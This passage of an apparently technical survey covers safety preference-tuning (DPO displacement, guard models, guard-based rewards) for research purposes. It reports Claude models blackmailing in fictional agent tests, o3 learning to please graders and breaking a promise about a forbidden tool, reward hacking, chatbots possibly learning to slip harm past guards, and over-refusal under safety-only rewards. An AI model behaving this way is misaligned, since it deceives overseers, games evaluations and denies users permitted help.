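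*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to the same problem. It keeps the boundary between refusing and complying, and tries to make refusals more useful by adding explanations and safe alternatives.

### When the safe answer becomes less likely

Outcome B in the worked pair happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Google's Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

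In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, because the models already refused most of the prompts. This matters because, in a smaller experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and similar words usually have similar lists. Suppose "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 0), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. When DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", it pushes the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −2). The disagreement that both words share cancels out, leaving only a push against emphasis. Multiplying each word's numbers by the matching numbers in the push and adding the results gives the change in that word's score. "No" changes by −2, "Never"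 by −6 and "Yes" by 0, so "Yes" gains relative to both. Another part of the update raises the score of "No" directly, but it may not be enough to offset the gain for "Yes".

The same can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues measure the risk with a similarity score:

`CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w`

`H_w` is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the preferred answer, `H_l` is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

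A second remedy adds a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. This prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) similarly has the model imitate safe answers before DPO. In its tests, DPO alone improved safety but made the writing worse, while imitation followed by DPO gave safe and fluent answers.

SafeDPO's rules offer only partial protection, because they discard pairs of unsafe answers but keep pairs of safe ones, including pairs of similar refusals. Limiting the gap between answers, as a variant called IPO does, isn't a reliable fix either, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO.

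Models trained with DPO can also overfit, learning the training pairs too closely to do well on new prompts. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to models learning one answer in a pair better than the other. To compensate, they adjust how strongly the model is trained on each answer, and they report better safety with little loss of general ability.

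### Safety in the first few words

Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation. Training can therefore make a generator much safer by changing only the first few words of its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that standard safety training often has most of its effect on those words. If an answer doesn't open with a refusal, the training does much less to keep the rest of it from being harmful.

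Applying DPO in stages can make a generator suppress harmful text further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests this by measuring how strongly the generator suppresses each token of 200 harmful answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged version was also harder to mislead with a harmful opening.

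Another approach is to train the generator to refuse even when it is partway through a harmful answer. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) does this, and separately trains the generator to unlearn harmful knowledge. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that the deeper problem is a lack of reasoning, because models often reject harmful prompts without understanding why they are harmful.

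A generator may also continue a harmful answer even when its internal state shows signs of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs grow clearer as the answer gets longer, but are hard to detect in the answer's own tokens. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn makes them much easier to detect. A simple classifier, much like Anthropic's linear probe, can then pick them up from the model's internal state. This makes the generator's safety training useful late in an answer, but it requires an extra check during generation.

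### Training that doesn't carry over

Safety training may also fail to carry over to situations unlike its examples. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is the main reason the model sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as an agent in fictional test scenarios.

They first tried to fix this by training on dilemmas similar to the test. About 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked worse than selecting them without it, probably because the model's scores were a poor measure of how well an agent behaved.

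Even the successful version of this training didn't improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour, so a company that trained this way could get a good test score without fixing the wider problem. Training on conversations that give users advice generalized better. It matched the best result from the test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained this way also did best in a broader audit.

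Other kinds of variety in the training data helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chats about harmful requests also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

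These tests measured an agent's own misconduct, not whether it gives users harmful information, and most of the experiments used supervised examples instead of comparisons. The researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. For harmful text, the results suggest that adding past failures to the training data may fix those failures without making the generator much safer elsewhere.

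### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a generator to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The model answered 4 when a stray note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is doing this, because a model that follows its developers' intentions and one that tries to please the grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users or developers prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. They then calculated:

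`grader gap = share using the style when the grader rewards it − share using it when the grader rewards the opposite`

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users or developers instead would have a negative gap.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's preference between other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

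The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in grading had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 run trained for capability without safety training, so it doesn't show how strong this tendency is in a finished chatbot. But RLHF and RLAIF also reward whatever scores well with an imperfect judge. A generator trained this way might avoid harmful answers mainly when the context suggests they will be graded, and safety tests would then overstate how safe it is in ordinary use.

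Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for this during training as well as after release. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that if flawed training is likely to produce some kind of reward-seeking, developers could steer it towards a harmless form chosen in advance. Both approaches depend on the developer, because a company that rents a finished model can't inspect earlier versions or change how it was trained.

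## Preference-tuning the guard model itself

Many guard models are language models that generate their verdicts as text, so developers can use preference-tuning on them too. Guards are easier to tune this way than chatbots because most training examples already have a label, which lets a program check which of two verdicts is right without a person or a reward model. But developers can use the same labels for ordinary supervised training, so a preference step is worthwhile only if it adds something that supervised training doesn't.

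### GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write out their reasoning before the verdict. They collected 127,544 labelled examples from four public datasets, about two thirds of them from WildGuard's training data. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning steps that lead to those labels. They then used supervised training to teach the guards to write these steps and judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

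Next, the researchers had the guard judge each example several times, with some randomness in its output. When the verdicts were mixed, such as five right and three wrong for a harmless question about picking locks, they randomly chose one right answer and one wrong answer, each with its reasoning, to form a pair for DPO. Examples whose verdicts were all right or all wrong were not used to form pairs. To find more mixed cases, they trained three more guards on parts of the data and added the examples on which those guards gave mixed verdicts. They ended up with between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the guard. A pair's weight in the loss was as high as 1.2 if most of the verdicts were wrong, and as low as 0.8 if most were right.

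Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, which leaves out parts of a method to measure what each contributes. The table shows F1 averaged over the three tasks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 74.3% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7% | 72.7% | 67.5% |
| Written reasoning | 81.0% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Written reasoning, then DPO | 82.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |

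Most of the improvement comes from supervised training on written reasoning, while DPO adds 0.7 to 1.0 points. A third of the average score is based on recognising refusals rather than harm. On the two harm tasks, the smallest guard gained 1.3 points for responses and lost 1.4 for prompts, while the larger guards gained about one point.

Even that point may not come from the preferences. To keep the guard from degenerating, Liu and colleagues continued supervised training during DPO and gave its loss a weight of 2, so the guard also got extra supervised training on difficult examples. Training a version only on the preferred answers would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

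The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 81.1% on six sets of prompts, compared with 78.0% for WildGuard and 68.5% for Llama Guard 3. It beat both only on the three sets that come from the same sources as its training data. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which was not one of those sources, it scored 72.0%, compared with 79.7% for Llama Guard 3.

The researchers then had three people review a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors, alongside its explanations, and correct the labels they thought were wrong. These corrections raised GuardReasoner's average on prompts to 89.9% but Llama Guard 3's only to 69.4%. The reviewers looked only at labels that had counted against GuardReasoner, so the corrected scores favour it.

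### DuoGuard

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, applied DPO to the model that writes the guard's training examples rather than to the guard itself. They wanted their guard, DuoGuard, to work in French, German and Spanish as well as English, but 81% of their roughly two million labelled examples from public sources were in English.

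In each round of training, an uncensored language model (the writer) takes a labelled example and writes eight new ones meant to have the same label. An untuned copy of the writer rates how harmful each new example is, and a program drops those whose rating doesn't fit the label. DuoGuard, a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, then classifies the rest. The researchers add the examples it gets wrong to the training data and retrain DuoGuard from scratch with an ordinary supervised loss. They then use DPO to make the writer more likely to produce examples that DuoGuard got wrong, relative to those it got right, so the next round's examples should be harder to classify.

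The writer tries to maximise this quantity, and the guard tries to minimise it:

`average of −log p(correct label) − β × KL(writer, original writer)`

Here `p` is the probability the guard gives to the correct label. The writer's reward is 0.11 when `p` is 0.9 and 2.30 when `p` is 0.1. As in RLHF, the `KL` penalty keeps the writer close to its starting point. Without a check on the labels, the writer could also get a high reward by producing harmless text under a "harmful" label, because the guard's correct verdict would count as an error.

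Deng and colleagues prove that, if `β` is large enough and a few other conditions hold, the two models settle into an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that both models are probability tables that update perfectly. It doesn't cover the filtering, or harmful text unlike what the writer produces.

On six English test sets, DuoGuard averaged 74.9%, compared with 63.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. In German, the scores were 71.9% and 61.3%. Much of the lead comes from the RTP-LX test set, which contains coarse language that Llama Guard's policy doesn't cover. Without RTP-LX, the English lead shrinks from 11.5 points to about 5.

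The paper has no ablation of the preference step, such as a guard trained on examples from an untuned writer. But Deng and colleagues report substantial gains in all three other languages after the first round, and the writer produces that round's examples before it has had any DPO. Only 13% of those new examples were in English, so the extra French, German and Spanish text probably accounts for much of the benefit. Adding existing French examples to English ones had a similar effect, raising F1 on a French translation of OpenAI's moderation dataset from 51.3% to 65.2%.

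### Matching data matters more

Islam and colleagues compare GuardReasoner with guards that had no preference step. These include their own LR-GUARD, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on labels and another guard's reasoning, and a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder by Islam and Surdeanu. They trained a separate copy of these two guards on each of three datasets. The table shows F1 on prompts.

| Guard | Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | ToxicChat |
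|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8B | four datasets | 83.1% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| LR-GUARD | Aegis 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| LR-GUARD | WildGuard | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| LR-GUARD | ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Encoder | Aegis 2.0 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Encoder | WildGuard | 81.6% | 87.7% | 61.7% |
| Encoder | ToxicChat | 78.0% | 67.5% | 78.6% |

When trained on matching data, LR-GUARD clearly beats GuardReasoner on two of the sets and ties on the third, but it loses by 1 to 15 points when trained on other data. GuardReasoner's advantage is that a single model does fairly well on all three. Still, the choice of training data changes the score far more than DPO, which added about a point. A company with a few thousand labelled examples of its own traffic would probably do better to train on those before trying a preference step.

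### Rewarding correct verdicts

Several later guards, including the multilingual one in *MrGuard* (2025), use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The guard writes a group of answers to the same example, and a program gives each a reward, for instance 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then uses each answer's advantage:

`advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation`

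If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −1.73 and becomes less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the guard learns nothing from the example. GRPO therefore concentrates training on the kind of mixed cases that Liu and colleagues had to search for, and new ones keep emerging as the guard changes.

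*GSPR* (2025) gives the best evidence that this helps. It compares the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same data with either supervised training or GRPO. On one test set, F1 was 70.1% with supervised training and 74.8% with GRPO. On three others, GRPO raised F1 by about a point or less, but the guard named the right category of harm much more often, rising from 33% to 58%, from 50% to 90%, and from 62% to 80% of the time. That is useful to an operator who handles self-harm differently from fraud. An older method, PPO, did about as well as GRPO, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the algorithm.

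Reinforcement learning can also use examples that supervised training has to discard. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate phones. The guard first learns to imitate a teacher model's reasoning, and the researchers dropped every step on which the teacher's verdict contradicted the label so that the guard wouldn't learn faulty reasoning. GRPO needs only the label, so they could restore those steps, which are probably among the harder ones. Liu and colleagues avoided such contradictions by telling GPT-4o the correct label, but GPT-4o may then have justified verdicts it wouldn't have reached by itself.

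*ProGuard* (2025) drops the supervised stage, on the grounds that imitating a teacher narrows a guard's reasoning and tends to make it wordy. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) keeps the stage but reports that heavy supervised training makes a guard flag more harmless text. Its GRPO stage therefore uses separate data, including harmless datasets that the guard has not seen. This is a sensible precaution, but comparing the guard before and after GRPO would also measure the effect of the new data.

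### An outside test

In Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guards, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had a recall of 51.1% and DuoGuard 63.6%, while WildGuard, which had only supervised training, reached 73.8%. GuardReasoner's lower recall is surprising because its training data include WildGuard's, and it had beaten WildGuard on prompts in its developers' tests. GuardReasoner flagged text less readily, with a false-alarm rate of 22% against WildGuard's 33%, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

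Model size explains little of the difference in performance. In the developers' own tests, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored only 1.4 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter version, and tripling DuoGuard's size raised its English score by 1.3 points. The results for each type of harm are more informative.

| Type of harm | GuardReasoner | DuoGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 92% | 88% | 96% |
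| Violence | 88% | 84% | 97% |
| Threats | 51% | 24% | 58% |
| Harassment | 29% | 76% | 70% |
| Profanity | 19% | 77% | 56% |

GuardReasoner missed most of the harassment and profanity, while DuoGuard caught about three quarters of both. DuoGuard's training data include collections of toxic online comments and hate speech, where rude language often counts as harmful. GuardReasoner was trained mostly on prompts and responses written for chatbots. Most of the test's labels come from Perspective, which scores online comments, so they suit DuoGuard better.

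The high scores for violence and self-harm may be inflated. All the self-harm texts come from BeaverTails. Harsh and colleagues started with 27,186 texts from that dataset, exactly the number of BeaverTails examples in GuardReasoner's training data. The two sets are probably the same, which would mean GuardReasoner was trained on these texts and their labels. DuoGuard was also trained on BeaverTails.

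The test doesn't show that preference-tuning failed, because it didn't include a version of either guard without the preference step. GuardReasoner also ran without its reasoning, and DuoGuard ran only on English, so the test didn't measure what either method was mainly designed to improve. Running GuardReasoner with its reasoning on these texts, before and after DPO, would be a fairer test. Still, the low recall shows that good results on the developers' test sets don't carry over to a policy that counts insults and swearing as harmful.

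### Making the reasoning cheaper

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the same model trained only on labels. Liu and colleagues report that this raises the time per query from 14 to 36 milliseconds. Writing 260 tokens in 36 milliseconds means writing more than 7,000 tokens a second, which a model of this size can do only by processing many queries at once. The 36 milliseconds is therefore an average across those queries, and a single user would wait much longer.

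*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) introduces CoLaGuard, which matches GuardReasoner's accuracy with 12.9 times less delay. Islam and colleagues report 342 milliseconds for CoLaGuard, which implies about 4.4 seconds for GuardReasoner, and that would be a noticeable wait before every answer.

One remedy is to shorten the guard's reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) trains a guard for text, images, video and audio using GRPO, with an added reward for answers that are both correct and short. This cut the reasoning to about 177 tokens, and the guard still did better than its supervised version on both prompts and responses. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards could keep their performance with shorter reasoning, or with a second mode that skips it.

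Alibaba's guard gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation only if the operator wants one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes the guard's training as mainly supervised, on 2.8 million examples. An explanation that comes after the verdict can't improve it, though learning to write explanations may still have helped the guard during training. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the guard was the best of 18 at judging responses, so a guard can do well without writing its reasoning first.

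Other guards reason without writing words, which researchers call latent reasoning. CoLaGuard's training replaces the written steps, one stage at a time, with lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself as input. *RealGuard* (2026) lets the guard stop reasoning early on easy cases and uses a separate decoder to write explanations on demand.

LR-GUARD instead adds 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt: 8 for a harmless interpretation, 8 for a harmful one and 16 for weighing the two. The model processes all of them in a single pass. Islam and colleagues train its internal states at these tokens to resemble those of a teacher model that writes out the same three stages. When the teacher's verdict is wrong, they ignore the verdict and the weighing, and give the two interpretations less influence.

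| Output | Teacher, one query at a time | LR-GUARD, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 9.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Verdict and the harmful phrases | 9.8 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| The same, with written reasoning | 9.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

LR-GUARD had a higher F1 than its teacher in six of nine combinations of training and test data. This suggests that a guard gets much of the benefit of reasoning from learning it during training, and doesn't have to write it out for every verdict.

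The hidden steps affect the verdict. When the researchers replaced LR-GUARD's internal states at the special tokens with states from an example with the opposite label, its confidence in the correct label generally fell. But LR-GUARD reconstructs its written reasoning only after it has given a verdict, and it was trained to reproduce the teacher's text. A reviewer therefore reads a plausible argument for the verdict, which may not be the reason the guard reached it. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* also warns that a guard can inherit biases from the reasoning it learned from, and that these may be harder to detect when it no longer writes that reasoning down.

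## Using a guard model's verdicts to train the chatbot

A guard model's verdicts can also serve as the reward in preference-tuning. This needs no new human labels, but the chatbot learns from the guard's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. A harmful answer that the guard passes can earn the same reward as a harmless one.

### Rewarding answers that Qwen3Guard considers safe

The Qwen team used its 4-billion-parameter guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives two reward formulas. The simpler one depends only on safety:

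`reward = 1 if the guard rates both the reasoning and the answer "safe", otherwise 0`

An answer rated "controversial" earns 0, just like an unsafe one. A chatbot could always earn the reward by refusing every request, so the team also designed a hybrid reward. It combines a helpfulness score `h` from a separate reward model with the guard's verdicts on whether the text is unsafe and whether the answer is a refusal.

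| What the guard finds | Reward |
|---|---|
| The reasoning or the answer is unsafe | `min(−10, h)` |
| The answer is a refusal | `min(−5, h)` |
| Neither | `h` |

Here `min` means the lower of the two numbers. An answer with a helpfulness score of 3 gets 3 if it is safe and −10 if it is unsafe. A refusal gets at most −5, so it usually scores higher than an unsafe answer but lower than a safe one, unless the safe answer is very unhelpful.

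The training prompts all came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some plainly worded and some disguised. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. The training algorithm is a relative of GRPO, so the chatbot would have learned little from those prompts. Dropping them left 6,700 samples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning.

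The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, judged the answers. The team left out Qwen3Guard because a chatbot that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have got a higher score than it deserved.

| Mode and training | Safe, says WildGuard | Safe, says Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
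| Direct answers, safety reward | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Direct answers, hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| With reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| With reasoning, safety reward | 100% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| With reasoning, hybrid reward | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

With the safety reward alone, the chatbot learned to refuse. The refusal rates probably cover harmful prompts too, since several don't correspond to a whole number of the 210 harmless prompts. Refusing a harmful prompt is often right, so not all of these refusals are over-refusal. But even if the chatbot refused all 2,000 harmful prompts, a rate of 96.6% would mean it also refused about 135 of the harmless ones.

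The trained chatbot could still handle ordinary requests. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult everyday tasks, fell only from 9.5% to 8.5% for direct answers, and its math score barely changed. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that resembled its training prompts.

The hybrid reward penalised refusals even when the request was harmful. If the refusal rates cover the harmful prompts, the chatbot must have answered most of them with text that WildGuard classified as neither harmful nor a refusal. That is close to the behaviour OpenAI aims for with safe-completions. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose slightly in both modes. The largest loss was on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where the score with reasoning fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

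### Why the two judges disagree

Before hybrid training, WildGuard classified 35.3% of the chatbot's direct answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B, already the stricter judge, classified 52.5% as unsafe. After training, the figures were 1.9% for WildGuard and 13.5% for Qwen3-235B. The chatbot became much safer by either measure, but unsafe answers fell by about 95% according to WildGuard and 74% according to Qwen3-235B.

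Before the chatbot's training, WildGuard passed at least a third of the answers that Qwen3-235B labeled unsafe. After training, it passed at least 86% of such answers.

One possible reason is that the remaining problems are milder. A chatbot that has learned to avoid both refusals and dangerous instructions will often give partial help, and judges are more likely to disagree about a general overview of a crime than about step-by-step directions. The hybrid formula may have encouraged partial help. It penalises "unsafe" text but does not specify how to treat text rated "controversial". If controversial answers were not penalised, the chatbot could earn a high reward for borderline help.

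Alternatively, the chatbot may have learned to write harmful answers that guard models tend to miss. WildGuard wasn't used in training, but it could share some of Qwen3Guard's weaknesses. The Qwen3-235B judge found many more problems, even though an earlier version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, which might have made it more likely than WildGuard to agree with Qwen3Guard. Perhaps a much larger model can recognise harm that a small guard trained on its labels cannot.

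The published results can't separate these explanations. People would have to read a sample of the answers the judges disagreed on and rate how harmful each answer was. Until then, 86.5% is the more cautious estimate of how often the chatbot answered safely.

### Boundary Guidance and its theorem

A guard used in training often also screens the finished chatbot's answers. In their ICML paper *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue that developers should then train for the best result from the chatbot and guard together. They think training a chatbot merely to avoid blocks makes it write answers that only just pass, where the guard is most likely to be wrong. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that the guard scores far from its blocking threshold, on either side.

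The theorem behind it compares the value of showing an answer with the value of blocking it:

`U(t) = max(U_pass(t), U_block(t))`

Here `t` is the guard's score, and a higher score means harm is more likely. The theorem assumes that as the score rises, the value of showing an answer never increases and the value of blocking it never decreases. It also assumes that the threshold is the score at which the two values are equal. The system shows answers that score below the threshold and blocks those that score above it, so it does at least as well at every score as it does at the threshold.

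Suppose the score is the true probability of harm. Showing a harmless answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one is worth −1, and blocking is worth 0.

| Score | Value if shown | Value if blocked | Value with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The value is lowest at 0.5, as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't rise again above 0.5. If the penalty for wrongly blocking a harmless answer were 0.5, the threshold would move to 0.6, where the value would be −0.2. At a score of 0.9 the value would be −0.05, which is higher than at the threshold but far below the 0.8 at a score of 0.1. This difference is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require the values on the two sides of the threshold to be equally good.

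The reward in Ball and Haupt's experiments does treat them equally:

`reward = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|`

The bonus is the distance between 0.5 and `u`, a helpfulness score from a reward model. Answers that score 0.02 and 0.98 both get a bonus of 0.48, while one that scores 0.45 gets 0.05. The generator can therefore get a large bonus by writing something clearly harmful that the filter will block. This would be risky if the generator ran without its filter, as Anthropic's models did on the company's contractor platforms.

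The theorem also applies only to a fixed generator. If answers with a score of 0.1 are harmful 10% of the time before training, that share may change once training favours low scores. Ball and Haupt acknowledge the related problem that the method could lead to more answers about which the guard is confident but wrong. This matters because many guards are overconfident.

### What the training achieved

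Ball and Haupt trained four generators with GRPO on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 attempts to get around safeguards, 3,000 ordinary requests and 880 harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 supplied the safety scores during training and filtered the answers during testing. GPT-4.1 then rated harm from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4. Blocked answers automatically got a 0 for harm and a 1 for helpfulness, so the ratings describe the generator and filter together.

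They also trained some versions on only the distance from the threshold and others on only the helpfulness score. Each cell gives average harm, then average helpfulness.

| Generator | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Distance only | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.15 / 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.76 |
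| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.11 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.80 | 0.05 / 2.79 |

Boundary Guidance reduced the harm score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.19 to 0.04 with almost no change in helpfulness. If every harmful answer were rated 2, the share of harmful answers would have fallen from about 9.5% to 2%. On harmful questions, the share of answers that the guard model scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 98%, as intended.

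The last column makes it doubtful that avoiding the threshold caused the improvement. Training the same Qwen model on helpfulness alone reduced harm to 0.03, so the guard's bonus added nothing measurable. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the bonus. One likely explanation is that the reward model's own training comparisons already favoured safe answers. Ball and Haupt also didn't rescale the reward model's scores, so a bonus of at most 0.5 may have had little influence next to them.

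Distance alone worked about as well as helpfulness alone for the three larger generators, which is useful to a company that has a guard but no good reward model. The Qwen team's safety-only reward, by contrast, led to mass refusals. Ball and Haupt included ordinary requests in their training data, and nearly all answers to these requests were already far from the threshold, so the generator had less to gain from refusing them.

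The reduction in harm was replicated with a second judge, but the helpfulness results were not. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the distance-only versions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.08, and its helpfulness fell from 3.03 to 2.79. Only the largest generator improved on both measures. Ball and Haupt ran each training setup once. They also limited answers to 96 tokens in training, so the results provide little evidence about long responses, in which harm can appear late.

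### Where Boundary Guidance failed

The smallest generator, trained on distance alone, learned to refuse nearly everything. Its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24, where 1 is the lowest rating. Ball and Haupt think it was too small to learn a better way to earn the reward.

GRPO may have contributed, because it scales rewards to the spread within each group, so a tiny difference can count as much as a large one. If seven helpful answers each earn 0.495 and one refusal earns 0.499, the refusal gets a large advantage even though the guard rates all eight as clearly safe.

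Weak guards also reduce helpfulness. Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on distance alone with two smaller guards, and each guard then filtered the outputs of the model it had helped train.

| Guard | Harm before | Harm after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.46 | 0.11 | 2.99 | 2.10 |
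| Granite Guardian, 125M | 0.50 | 0.14 | 3.02 | 2.71 |

Training reduced harm more in the systems with smaller guards, but only because those guards had let more harmful outputs through to begin with. After training, these systems were still more harmful than the one with Llama Guard 2, and the one with ShieldGemma was also much less helpful.

In a third variation, Ball and Haupt used the guard's verdict on the prompt to decide which side of the threshold to reward:

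`reward = sgn(t_p − 0.5) × (t − 0.5)`

`t_p` is the prompt's score, and `sgn` is +1 if the number in brackets is positive and −1 if it is negative. The generator gets a higher reward for safer answers to safe prompts and for more harmful answers to unsafe prompts. The more harmful answers are meant to be easy for the filter to catch.

Harm rose for three of the four generators, from 0.19 to 0.29 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest. Helpfulness fell for all four, partly because the filter now blocked far more answers. For the largest generator, blocked answers in the test rose from 33 to 305.

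Harm rose because the generator gave more harmful answers, and the guard missed some of them. If a generator answers 10 of 100 harmful requests and the guard catches 90% of the harmful answers, one gets through. If training makes the generator answer all 100, ten get through, and the guard would have to catch 99% to let only one through. The ordinary Boundary Guidance reward is also high for clearly harmful answers, so its success probably depended on the generators moving mostly towards the safe side.

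### Does avoiding blocks lead to the threshold?

Whether Ball and Haupt's starting premise holds depends on the kind of signal the guard gives. With a pass-or-block signal, an answer that barely passes gets the same reward as one that is obviously safe, so training doesn't push the generator further from the threshold. With a continuous score, safer answers keep getting higher rewards even past that threshold.

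To see how much this can matter, suppose that 70% of a generator's answers to one prompt score 0.8, 20% score 0.45 and 10% score 0.05. The table gives each group's share of the answers after ideal training with `β` at 0.1, calculated from the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

| Guard's score | Before training | Reward of 1 for passing | Reward of 1 − score | Reward for distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
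| 0.8, blocked | 70% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 60.1% |
| 0.45, barely passes | 20% | 66.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.05, clearly passes | 10% | 33.3% | 96.1% | 38.5% |

The pass-or-block reward makes borderline and clearly safe answers more likely by the same factor, since both pass. Borderline answers become the majority because they were already twice as common as clearly safe ones. If most passing answers to a prompt were clearly safe before training, most would still be clearly safe afterwards. The premise therefore holds mainly for prompts on which the generator usually writes something the guard would block.

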